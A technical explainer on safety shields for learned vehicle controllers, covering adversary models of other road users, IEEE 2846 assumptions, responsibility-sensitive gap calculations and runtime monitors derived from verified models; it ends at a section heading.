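# Detecting when other agents break a safety shield's assumptions, and falling back safely

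## What a game-derived shield assumes about other agents

A safety shield is software that sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It allows an action only if the machine can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes another action. Engineers use shields mainly around controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a controller may perform well on average but badly in situations that were rare in its training. The shield doesn't need to know how the controller chose an action, but it does need a model of the world. If that world contains other drivers, pedestrians or pilots, the model has to include what they might do.

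Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to learning controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or correct an unsafe choice afterward.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a neural network to follow another car on a simulated highway. In 1,000 runs behind a car that braked hard, the network crashed 996 times without a shield and never with one. The simulated traffic had seldom braked hard during training, so they trained a second network among cars that often did. This network did not crash in 1,000 test runs, but an exhaustive mathematical check revealed thousands of starting situations from which it did. Designers derive shields from games because a shield has to handle the worst situation, which tests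 can miss because they only sample situations.

### The safety game

A safety game has two players, the controller and the environment. The environment represents everything the controller does not command, including other agents. In each turn, the environment makes a move, the controller responds with an action, and the two together determine the next state. The controller wins if play never enters an unsafe state.

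*Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) distinguishes true competition, as between two football teams of robots, from "analytic competition", where the designer assumes opposition in order to analyze the worst case. A designer can treat other drivers as opponents in this second sense without supposing that they want a crash. Two robots that do not know each other's goals are already in analytic competition.

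The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe against every move the environment may make. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible states into a fine grid and defines the region so that a computer can find it by elimination. The procedure starts with all the cells that contain no crash. It then removes every cell in which, whatever action the controller takes, the environment has some reply that leads outside the remaining set, and repeats this until a pass removes nothing. The remaining cells form the winning region, and the permitted actions in a cell are those whose possible outcomes all stay in the region.

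Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Their shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Under the model, a tank at 94 litres could fill completely after three seconds of full inflow with no outflow, though it quite possibly would never overflow.

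A shield built this way interferes as little as it can. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) states the standard result that the shield disables an action exactly when allowing it would make a guarantee of safety impossible. This is good for performance, but it lets the controller go right up to the edge of the winning region, which leaves no margin for an opponent who behaves slightly worse than the model allows.

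### Limits on the opponent

The adversary model is the set of behaviours that the game allows the other agents. It has to limit those behaviours, because against an opponent without limits the winning region of a car in traffic is empty, or close to it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a car boxed in on all sides, which cannot avoid a collision if the surrounding cars close in.

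How tight the limits must be depends on what the controller can do. Platzer's *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) considers an airship that has to avoid an obstacle in a steady wind with gusts. If the gusts can exceed the propeller's thrust, the ship is helpless. If the propeller is stronger than the wind and gusts together, the ship can simply overpower them. In between, the ship can stay safe only by clever steering, and only if it learns of each obstacle early enough. The gusts are the opponent in this game, and their maximum strength is the adversary model.

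The limits a shield assumes on other agents can come from physics or from rules. For a robot that meets another of unknown purpose, Platzer starts from the cautious assumption that the other robot might do anything it is physically capable of. Traffic engineers usually assume further limits, for instance that nobody cuts in recklessly, because assuming only physical limits would make the road almost unusable. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, treat the choice of assumption as an optimisation problem. Given a game the controller cannot win, they seek an assumption that restricts the environment as little as possible while making the game winnable.

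Two research groups can also make different assumptions about other agents in what looks like the same scene. In the cruise-control game of Brorholt and colleagues, the car in front may reverse, and the shield then makes the follower reverse too. Prebet and colleagues exclude backward motion altogether, so a reversing leader falls outside their game.

Designers could assign probabilities to the other agents' moves instead of hard limits, but the shield could then no longer guarantee that a bad state never occurs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields do not even guarantee that the chance of a bad state stays below a chosen threshold.

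### Games with continuous motion

A car's position and speed change continuously, while its driver or computer makes decisions at separate moments. A game that combines continuous change with separate decisions is called a hybrid game, and differential game logic is Platzer's language for writing such games down and proving who can win them. A game in this language looks like a short program, with steps for setting values ("acceleration becomes −6"), changing values continuously according to a differential equation, making choices, repeating parts of the game and testing conditions. Each choice belongs to one of two players, traditionally called Angel and Demon.

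Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, give a tiny example. A point sits at position x on a line. Demon sets its velocity to 1 or −1, and Angel then decides how long it moves. Demon wants x to be anything but zero at the end. From the right of zero he sends the point further right, and no duration helps Angel; from the left he sends it left. If the point starts at exactly zero, Angel lets it move for no time at all and wins. Demon's winning region is therefore every x except zero. In symbols:

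[(v := 1 ∩ v := −1); {x′ = v}] x ≠ 0

The symbol ∩ marks a choice that Demon makes, and x′ = v means that x changes at rate v. The formula [α]φ means that Demon has a strategy in the game α that ends in a state where φ is true, whatever Angel does. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has such a strategy, whatever Demon does. Either player can represent the controller. Kabra and colleagues used Demon in that work, while *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) uses Angel.

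Tests carry the limits. A player who fails a test loses on the spot. The leading car's turn in the model of Prebet and colleagues consists of two steps: pick any acceleration at all, then check that it lies between the hardest braking and the hardest acceleration the model allows. That check is most of the adversary model, in one line. (Their proof uses differential dynamic logic, a simpler relative with no second player, in which safety must hold in every run that passes the tests. This is enough once the designers have fixed the rule for the follower.)

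Under the game's rules, a lead car that brakes at 9 m/s² when the assumed limit is 8 m/s² forfeits, but on the road the car behind can still hit it.

### What the guarantee covers

The result is a conditional guarantee, a proof that the system is safe if the assumptions hold. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, write it as an implication from assumptions to guarantees, Ass → Gua. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so the system fails the specification only when the environment satisfies the assumptions and the system violates the guarantees. Once the environment has violated an assumption, every later behaviour of the system satisfies the specification equally well.

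Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a controller computed automatically from this specification may stop serving all planes and still satisfy the specification. A system can also satisfy it by causing the environment to break the assumption. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, then injures one in the last few minutes.

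The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues contains the same clause. When the observed world departs from the model, their game moves to a "paradise state", from which the controller always wins. This rule is reasonable because the controller only has to work in worlds that fit the model, and without the rule the game would often be impossible to win. But it also means that the computation never looks for a good action after a departure, so no theorem guarantees that the controller will keep driving sensibly, though it may well do so.

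Departures from a shield's model occur even in simulation, where Prebet and colleagues met several. Their simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the range their model allowed, and they had to loosen a check that would otherwise have switched the shield off. In the simulator's default set-up, the "brake" command only lowered a car's target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 sped up to 15 when told to brake. They state that their proof applies to the written specification, not to a simulator that contradicts it. Yet the usual practice, according to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to treat the model behind a shield as fixed and correct.

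Brorholt and colleagues give a weaker guarantee still, because they work out the moves in their game by simulating sample points from each cell and can miss a move that the environment has. Instead of a proof, they offer a statistical result for cruise control, which is that at least 99.9995 per cent of runs are safe, with 99 per cent confidence. Those runs come from the same model, so this figure also depends on the other car behaving as modelled.

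### Safety assumptions and liveness assumptions

Whether anyone can detect another agent breaking an assumption depends first on the assumption's logical form. A safety assumption says that something never happens. If it fails, it fails at a definite moment, and the record up to that moment proves the failure whatever happens later. Alshiekh and colleagues define safety specifications by this property, requiring every forbidden history to have a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s²" is a safety assumption. "A pedestrian who steps off the kerb reaches the other side within 20 seconds" is another, since any failure is certain once the 20 seconds have passed.

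A liveness assumption has the form "this happens eventually". Without the 20-second limit, the pedestrian can stand in the road for an hour without violating the assumption. No finite observation can refute it because, as Bloem and colleagues explain, we may not have waited long enough.

Chatterjee and colleagues express a safety assumption by deleting some of the environment's moves from the game. A liveness assumption keeps all the moves but adds a fairness condition, roughly that the environment cannot avoid certain moves forever. Safety assumptions are often enough for collision avoidance. Liveness assumptions matter when the controller also has to get somewhere. A car at a junction can stay safe by never setting off, but it will cross only if a gap in the traffic eventually comes. To check a liveness assumption at run time, a designer has to put a deadline on it, which makes the assumption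 stronger and easier to break.

### Two cars at 20 m/s

One car follows another in a single lane, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 s to react, does not accelerate in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The adversary model lets the leader brake at up to 8 m/s². How large must the gap be?

The answer comes from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of mathematical driving rules that researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced. Hasuo's account of it gives the condition

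gap > max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

where v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed, ρ the reaction time, a the most the follower might accelerate while reacting, b the follower's braking and B the hardest braking by the leader. Hasuo ignores the lengths of the cars.

The proof starts from the worst case, in which the leader immediately brakes at its limit until it stops, and the follower uses its whole reaction time before braking. Because the follower brakes less hard than the leader (b < B), the gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the follower stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the follower stops, so checking those two moments is enough.

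With a = 0 the sum has three parts:

- While reacting, the follower covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m.
- While braking, it covers 20²/(2 × 6) = 400/12 = 33.3 m.
- The leader covers 20²/(2 × 8) = 400/16 = 25 m before it stops.

The required gap is 10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 m. The same manoeuvre, moment by moment:

| Time since the leader braked | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Leader has travelled | Follower has travelled | Gap lost |
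|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 16 m/s | 20 m/s | 9 m | 10 m | 1 m |
| 2.5 s | 0 m/s | 8 m/s | 25 m | 38 m | 13 m |
| 3.8 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 25 m | 43.3 m | 18.3 m |

More than half of the 18.3 m is the distance the follower travels during its half-second reaction. A follower already braking at 20 m/s needs only the difference between the two stopping distances, 8.3 m. If a shield guards the follower and decides every half-second, it can let the controller hold its speed until the next decision when the gap is above 18.3 m. Between 8.3 and 18.3 m, the shield must stop the controller from holding speed, though full braking still keeps the car safe. Below 8.3 m, at these speeds, the car has left the winning region. Prebet and colleagues' condition for holding speed uses the same sum plus one car length.

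The required gap depends on the speeds of both vehicles. It falls to 7.1 m when both travel at 10 m/s, and rises to 39.6 m when the follower travels at 25 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s. It also depends on the assumed reaction time, braking and acceleration. Hasuo cites one set of values in which the follower reacts faster, in 0.3 s, but brakes more gently, at 4 m/s², and may accelerate at 2 m/s² while reacting. With those values, the required gap at 20 m/s is 34.1 m.

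A violation, in this example, is any behaviour by the leader that the game does not allow, such as braking harder than 8 m/s². Because that limit is a safety assumption, a single correctly measured instant at 9 m/s² is enough. A leader that hits a fallen tree and stops instantly also commits a violation, even though its driver did nothing wrong. Hasuo sets aside such events, using the example of a car hit by a comet. Braking at the full 8 m/s² on an empty road for no reason is dangerous but not a violation, because the 18.3 m gap already allows for it. If the follower's own brakes manage only 5 m/s² on a wet road, one of the proof's assumptions also fails, but the fault is in the protected car, so it is not a violation by another agent. A leader that brakes at 9 m/s² violates the adversary model whether it is 19 m or 200 m ahead, even if no one is harmed.

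## Listing the assumptions and deciding which can be checked

The guarantee for the two cars at 20 m/s depends on only one number about another driver, the leader's hardest braking. Ordinary traffic adds vehicles behind, alongside and on crossing roads, as well as cyclists and pedestrians, and a shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about all of them. Some of these assumptions are hidden in a formula or a simulator setting. The first step is to list them, because a monitor, which is a runtime check that reports violations, can check only assumptions that somebody has written down.

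### What the IEEE standards require

For road vehicles, developers can start from the *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), usually called IEEE 2846 after the international engineering association that publishes it. It lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. The assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022), in an overview of the nearly final draft, defined as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

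The standard's working group built its list from common driving scenarios. For each kind of road user in a scenario, it asked which properties of motion, such as speed, braking and rate of turn, mattered for safety. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) uses the same method and keeps a property if it could bring the road user closer to the automated car. Sideways acceleration therefore counts for a car in the next lane but not for one directly behind.

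When an automated car follows another road user, the developer only needs to bound how hard that road user may brake. If a vehicle is also following the automated car, the developer must bound that vehicle's acceleration and response time, and set a minimum for its braking, because a driver behind who brakes too gently is also a danger. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the overview's sample bounds are on speed, rate of turn and response time.

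Each bound in IEEE 2846 is an inequality such as β(t) ≤ β_max, where β is the other vehicle's braking and β_max has no assigned value. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves refining the bounds to regulators or manufacturers. The standard also does not specify how the assumptions should depend on the roads and conditions a car is meant for.

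Two later documents extend the standard. The amendment 2846a adds lane-change scenarios and further types of road user. IEEE (2026) lists it as published in May 2026, with the approved draft on sale and the formal addendum due that summer. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025), numbered 3321-2024, addresses the numerical values missing from the standard. It covers ways to identify values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and validate them against performance targets. Because it provides methods rather than values, two developers could follow all three documents and still give their shields different adversary models.

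A designer has to add some assumptions that the standard omits. Its bounds all concern motion, so it does not include the assumption that other road users will respect right of way, which the overview warns they may violate at a junction. IEEE's working group also puts perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope. If a shield's proof requires the sensors to detect every car within 60 m, the designer has to list that too, although it is not an assumption about another agent.

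Regulators sometimes set the values of these assumptions. The overview cites a German rule that lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements the safety model in UN Regulation 157 with a braking limit of 7 m/s² for the other vehicle and a reaction time of 0.75 s. In the two-car example, changing only the braking limit to 10 m/s² raises the required gap from 18.3 m to 23.3 m, and changing it to 7 m/s² lowers the gap to 14.8 m.

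Weast points out in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) that if developers assumed the physical worst case, the following distance would always have to allow for the hardest-braking vehicle anywhere, such as a race car. Any lower assumed braking limit is a compromise, and a monitor is there to detect when a vehicle brakes harder than that limit.

### Taking bounds from recorded traffic

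Certad and colleagues tried to set the bounds from data. They used UniD, a set of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. In almost three hours of weekday traffic, the drone filmed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, searched for moments that matched any of four scenarios from the standard, and recorded how the surrounding road users moved. They used the largest value it found as the bound.

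For a vehicle ahead, across 328 cases, that value was 2.01 m/s², a quarter of the limit in the two-car example. A follower that assumed the leader could brake no harder than this would need a gap of only about 0.4 m at 20 m/s. The formula for stopping distances no longer applies, because the follower's brakes are stronger than the leader's assumed braking and the gap is smallest while both cars are still moving. Evidently nobody made an emergency stop in front of another car during those three hours. A maximum taken from ordinary traffic doesn't cover the emergencies in which the shield's guarantee has to hold.

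The method has other weaknesses. Among 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing without a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s and the highest acceleration was 6.45 m/s². These might be real sprints, but a maximum also picks up the worst tracking error in the data. For a vehicle behind, the minimum braking was 0.0001 m/s², which is practically none. That figure appears to be the gentlest braking in the recording, so a designer can't use it to tell how hard a driver would brake when necessary. The recordings contained no usable information on response time, so Certad and colleagues left it out.

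Published measurements also do not give a single value for a pedestrian's top speed. The IEEE overview lists top speeds from 1.8 m/s for walkers in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for a runner at a junction. The inventory should therefore record the source of each value, so that readers can tell whether it is a measured maximum, a regulator's figure or a guess.

### Physical limits and traffic rules

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) gives a fuller list of assumptions. Its software computes every position that other road users could reach in the next few seconds, and an automated car is safe if its planned path avoids all of them. The adversary model consists of eleven constraints on what the other road users may do. The paper bases each constraint on either a physical law or an international convention on road traffic.

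| Constraint on another vehicle | Basis | Default for cars | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total acceleration, including braking, stays below a limit | Tyre grip | 8 m/s² | Measured motion |
| Speed stays below an absolute limit | Physics and a technical standard | 70 m/s | Measured motion |
| Above a certain speed, the possible forward acceleration falls as speed rises | Engine power | Above 7 m/s | Measured motion |
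| Steering angle stays below a limit, and the vehicle does not turn round within its lane | Physics and traffic rules | 1 radian (57°) | Measured motion, vehicle dimensions |
| Speed stays below the speed limit times a factor | Traffic rules | 1.2 | Measured motion, speed limit |
| The vehicle does not reverse | Traffic rules | Forbidden | Measured motion, lane direction |
| Speed stays above a minimum | Traffic rules | −10 m/s | Measured motion, lane direction |
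| The vehicle stays on the parts of the road open to it | Traffic rules | Required | Map |
| The vehicle gives way where others have priority | Traffic rules | Required | Map, signals, surrounding traffic |
| The vehicle keeps out of lanes for oncoming traffic | Traffic rules | Required | Map with lane directions |
| The vehicle keeps a safe distance when it follows the protected car or merges in front of it | Traffic rules | Protected car reacts within 1 s | Positions and speeds of both cars, lanes |

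The negative minimum speed has no effect while reversing is banned. Once the software has dropped the ban, this minimum limits how fast a vehicle may reverse.

Even assumptions based on physical limits can be wrong, because physics gives only the form of the constraint and a person chooses the number. Tyre grip limits braking, but the German rule allows for 10 m/s², while Koschi and Althoff's default is 8 m/s². Their default limits for pedestrians are a speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 1 m/s², which a running person exceeds, and for tests in a car park they raised the acceleration to 2 m/s². The engine constraint allows a car at 20 m/s to accelerate at up to 8 × 7/20 = 2.8 m/s², and a powerful sports car may well exceed that.

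The traffic rules are different because drivers can break them at will. Koschi and Althoff allow for some violations in advance, for instance by tolerating speeds 20 per cent over the limit. Priority is harder to relax because a driver either gives way or does not. In Weast's example, a car has a green light while another driver runs the red. Insisting on the right of way would cause an avoidable crash, so responsibility-sensitive safety includes the rule that right of way is given, not taken. A shield that assumes others will give way therefore needs a monitor for that assumption more than for most others.

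Leaving a constraint off the list is safer than including one that turns out to be false. If Koschi and Althoff's software omits a traffic rule, the predicted set of positions only grows, so the car drives more cautiously than it needs to. If the software includes a rule that a driver then breaks, that driver can be somewhere the car assumed was free. It therefore makes sense to include a constraint only if the car could not drive acceptably without it.

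A planner can't do without some assumptions. On a test drive near Munich, the software had no priority data for an oncoming vehicle, so it predicted that the vehicle might cut across the test car's lane, and the planner found no safe path.

The inventory should also record how the constraints depend on each other. Koschi and Althoff can apply the safe-distance and turning constraints only while the other vehicle stays on the road and does not reverse. Once the vehicle has left the road, only the acceleration limit still applies. One violation can therefore remove several assumptions, including some that the driver has not broken.

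### What a monitor can observe

Another vehicle's acceleration, speed and reversing can be observed directly so, apart from sensor noise, bounds on them are as simple to check as the leader's limit of 8 m/s².

Reaction time and the minimum braking of a vehicle behind are harder to observe, because they show only when the driver has something to react to. If a driver follows the protected car for an hour on an empty motorway without needing to brake, that gives no evidence of how soon or how hard he would brake. To check such an assumption, a designer has to write the trigger into it, for example "if the protected car brakes harder than 3 m/s², the driver behind starts braking within one second".

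The trigger is hard to choose. According to *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, traditional ways of analysing response times come from controlled experiments with clearly defined stimuli and are hard to apply to real conflicts, where the stimulus is often ambiguous and changes continuously. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) links drivers' braking to looming, the growth of the vehicle ahead in the driver's view, which builds up as the situation develops. A monitor that starts timing when the brake lights come on may therefore report that a driver was slow when the driver responded promptly to what was visible.

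A reaction-time check also detects violations late. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the protected car brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver behind should react within one second but does not. The monitor cannot detect this until the second is over. By then the car behind has gained 3 m and is closing at 6 m/s. For assumptions like this, assuming a cautious value from the start probably protects better than a monitor.

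Checking most of the traffic rules requires a map and some knowledge of the situation. To tell whether a car is speeding, the software needs the limit for that stretch of road. To tell whether it has taken another car's right of way, the software needs the junction's layout, the state of the signals and the positions of other cars, some of which the protected car may not see. An error in any of this information can make a car appear to break a rule it has followed. In the scene where the planner found no safe path, the software also had no lane for a nearby cyclist, so it treated him as having left the permitted part of the road.

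The safe-distance rule is perhaps the most awkward assumption to check. It applies to a vehicle behind the protected car or merging in front of it, but not to one already ahead, because the protected car is then responsible for keeping the distance. A monitor therefore has to determine which vehicle moved in front of the other. Koschi and Althoff define a runtime test for each of their eleven constraints except this one.

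All eleven constraints, like the bounds in the IEEE overview, must hold at every moment, so they are safety assumptions in the logical sense. No monitor can refute a liveness assumption, such as the assumption that traffic eventually clears, in finite time. A designer who does not want to put a deadline on a liveness assumption can leave it out of the collision proof. The proof then still holds if traffic never clears, although the car may stop making progress.

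### Assumptions that hide a faulty controller

A monitor can check an assumption correctly and still be of no help, if the assumption has the wrong form. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how this happens with a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. Their model repeats four steps:

1. The environment sets the obstacle's position.
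2. A driving program requests an acceleration.
3. A safety controller, in effect a shield, passes the request on or brakes instead.
4. The car moves for at most T seconds.

No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The model therefore assumes that the obstacle is always at least a braking distance away:

x_c − x ≥ v²/(2b)

Here x is the car's position, x_c is the obstacle's position, v is the car's speed and b is its braking. The safety controller is faulty because it checks only that the car cannot reach the obstacle within the next T seconds, not that the car will still be able to stop afterwards.

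Let T be 1 s, b be 3 m/s² and the greatest possible acceleration 2 m/s². The car is stationary, 1 m from the obstacle, and the driving program requests 1.8 m/s². Even at 2 m/s² the car would cover only 1 m in the next second, so the controller allows the request. One second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 m to stop. To stop within 0.1 m, it would have to brake at about 16 m/s².

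A crash should follow, but none occurs in the model. The next round begins by testing the assumption again, and an obstacle 0.1 m away fails the test. The logic discards every run that fails a test, including every run in which the obstacle stays where it is. In the remaining runs, the obstacle has jumped at least 0.44 m further away. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this faulty controller safe with KeYmaera X, a computer program for checking such proofs. They call it an exploiting controller because it depends on the environment changing to make room for it.

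A fallback cannot fix this. A monitor of the obstacle assumption would report a violation when the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle, but the car would then need 0.54 m to stop. The unsafe decision came a second earlier, when the assumption still held and there was no violation to detect. The monitor would also attribute the violation to the obstacle, although the obstacle never moved and the car's own acceleration made the assumption false.

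An assumption about another agent is suspect if it mentions the protected car's own position or speed, because the protected car may be able to make it false. "The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s²" mentions only the leader. But if the protected car is the follower, it can make "The leader is never closer than the follower's stopping distance" false by speeding up. Koschi and Althoff's safe-distance rule also involves the protected car, which could put another driver in violation of the rule by cutting in too closely ahead of them.

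The opposite error is to assume so much that the safety controller never needs to act. In another version of the model, Selvaraj and colleagues kept the faulty controller but required that the driving program never request an acceleration that would take the car further in one round than its current braking distance. Since the obstacle is always at least that far away, the car cannot hit it whatever the safety controller does, and the proof succeeds even if the controller is deleted from the model. The requirement also prevents the car from ever setting off, because it starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that runtime monitoring could cause needless braking when a controller is unchallenged in this way.

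Both errors go undetected because the proofs use too weak a loop invariant. A loop invariant is a condition that holds at the start, that every round of the model preserves, and that implies safety. The faulty proofs use x ≤ x_c (the car has not passed the obstacle), which is still true 0.1 m before a crash.

To exclude an exploiting controller, Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition that must hold for every state:

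ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩(e = e₁)

In this formula, ζ is the invariant, s is the state of the car, e is the environment's present choice and e₁ is its next one. R lists the choices that must always remain open to the environment. In the example, the obstacle must always be able to stay put or move further away. The formula requires the assumptions to permit each of those choices in any state that satisfies the invariant. The invariant x ≤ x_c fails this condition because it includes the state 0.1 m from the obstacle, where the assumption forbids the obstacle from staying put. The stronger invariant v² ≤ 2b(x_c − x), which is the obstacle assumption itself, meets the condition. But the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the false proof no longer works.

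A corrected controller passes. It allows a request only if there is enough room for the worst acceleration during the next round and for braking to a stop afterwards. In the example, this requires 1 + 2²/(2 × 3) = 1.67 m, so the controller refuses the request when only 1 m is available. The condition still depends on the designer's choice of R, because it doesn't protect against behaviour missing from R.

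To exclude an unchallenged controller, the designer has to prove that the safety controller is sometimes necessary. This means proving that, from at least one state satisfying the invariant, the car can leave the invariant if the safety controller is removed. Showing that the model has at least one safe run is not enough. That check detects contradictory assumptions, which leave no runs at all, but the over-constrained model has plenty of safe runs. Even the stronger condition requires only one such state, so a controller can meet it in a model that still leaves out most of the dangers on a real road.

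## Deriving the runtime check from the verified model

Even when the assumptions are listed and have the right form, a hand-written runtime check can easily leave out a condition that the safety proof needs, and it may then pass when the proof no longer applies. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) avoids this by deriving the check from the verified model with a machine-checked proof. The method runs in KeYmaera X, the program Selvaraj and colleagues used to prove their faulty controller safe.

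### One question about two measurements

Checking the safety property or the loop invariant would be simpler, but either check would detect the problem too late. The safety property, that the cars have not collided, becomes false only when they collide. For the two cars, the loop invariant requires that a follower braking now would stop short of the leader's own stopping point. Once the invariant is false, the follower has left the winning region, and the proof covers none of its actions.

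Mitsch and Platzer instead compare two successive measurements, in four steps:

1. Start from a proved formula, init → [α∗] safe. Here α is one cycle of the model, in which the controller acts and then the world moves, including the other agents. The formula means that any number of such cycles, from a permitted starting state, ends in a safe state.
2. Write x for the values at one measurement and x⁺ for the values at the next.
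3. Form the question ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺). In a model without a second player, this is true if at least one run of α leads from the first values to the second.
4. Transform the question by proof into plain arithmetic on x and x⁺. The original formula contains choices and differential equations, which are hard to resolve quickly while driving. The final one contains only arithmetic, comparisons and logical connectives.

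KeYmaera X does the demanding computation before the car drives, so at run time the monitor only substitutes numbers into the check. The proof also prevents mistakes in writing the check. In Mitsch and Platzer's water tank example, the model sets a clock t to zero and then lets it run for at most ε seconds. Someone reading the model quickly might write the check t⁺ = 0, but the correct check is 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

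Suppose the invariant held at the first measurement and the monitor is satisfied at the second. Then some run of the model leads from the first measured state to the second. Since the proof covers every run, the invariant still holds. Later behavior is also safe as long as it fits the model, but the monitor can't show in advance that the next cycle will fit.

The runtime check also can't show what happened between measurements, only that some motion the model permits is consistent with them. Suppose the model limits the leader's braking to 8 m/s², but the leader brakes at 9 m/s² for 0.1 s and then coasts for 0.4 s, losing 0.9 m/s. A monitor that measures every half-second accepts this, because the model allows a loss of up to 4 m/s in that time. To guarantee anything about the time between measurements, Mitsch and Platzer have to assume a limit on how far the real motion can deviate from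 the model.

A failed check, for its part, means only that the proof no longer applies, not that a crash is near.

### Controller monitor and model monitor

Applying the same question to different parts of the cycle gives different monitors. A controller monitor covers only the controller's part. It checks a proposed action before it reaches the brakes or engine, and if the model doesn't permit the action, a safe one replaces it. For the two cars, this check is the shield's own test, which lets the follower hold its speed only if the gap is above 18.3 m.

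A model monitor covers the whole cycle, including the motion of the other agents, but it can only check that motion after it has happened. Ordinary software can stop when a check fails, but a car can't go back and choose a different action. Whether a fallback can still help depends on how much time remains.

Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor to reduce this problem. It checks whether, under the proposed action, any deviation from the model up to a stated size could take the system outside the invariant before the next cycle. If so, the system takes a safe action instead. If this check passed in the last cycle and the deviation stayed within the stated size, the system is still safe when the model monitor detects a violation.

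A monitor can report a violation because the model is inaccurate, even if no other agent misbehaved. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) derives both kinds of monitor for a bouncing ball whose model assumes that it loses no speed when it bounces. The controller monitor requires v⁺ = −v at the ground, where v and v⁺ are the ball's velocities before and after the bounce. Every real ball violates both monitors because it rebounds more slowly than it lands. Mitsch and Platzer advise revising a model if its monitor often reports violations.

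### The check for the leading car

The leader in the two-car example gives a short derivation. In this section v is the leader's speed and x its position. Suppose that in each cycle of at most T seconds the leader picks one acceleration a, between −B and A, and keeps it:

a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

The first step picks any number, the question mark introduces a test, and the conditions after "&" must hold throughout the motion. The monitor must determine whether some run of this program leads from x and v to x⁺ and v⁺ in the measured time t.

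1. Solve the motion. With a constant acceleration, the new speed is v + at and the distance travelled is vt + ½at².
2. Restate the question. There must be some a between −B and A for which v⁺ = v + at and x⁺ − x = vt + ½at².
3. Remove a, which nobody has measured. The first equation gives a = (v⁺ − v)/t. Putting this into the limits and into the second equation leaves only measured quantities.

The result is the model monitor for the leader:

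v − Bt ≤ v⁺ ≤ v + At, x⁺ − x = (v + v⁺)t/2, 0 ≤ t ≤ T

with both speeds at least zero. Let B be 8 m/s², A be 3 m/s² and the cycle half a second. A leader that was travelling at 20 m/s must now be travelling at between 16 and 21.5 m/s. If it braked at the full 8 m/s², it is at 16 m/s and has covered (20 + 16) × 0.5/2 = 9 m, so the check passes. If it braked at 9 m/s², it is at 15.5 m/s, and the monitor reports a violation.

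In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a model of this kind, with one acceleration per car per cycle, to prove responsibility-sensitive safety for two cars in one lane. They print part of the derived monitor, which checks the accelerations directly. When the gap is smaller than the safe distance, it requires the follower to brake and a moving leader to satisfy a₂ ≥ a_maxBrake, where a₂ is the leader's acceleration.

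That condition seems to lack a minus sign. The constant a_maxBrake is positive, so with a limit of 8 m/s² the formula accepts a moving leader only if it *speeds up* at 8 m/s² or more. In their text, Strauss and Mitsch allow the leader any acceleration or braking up to its maximum braking. A prover would not detect such an error, because a leader that speeds away makes safety easier to prove. Deriving a monitor by proof guarantees that it matches the model, so the monitor would contain the same error and report almost every moving leader as soon as the gap became too small.

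### Acceleration that varies within a cycle

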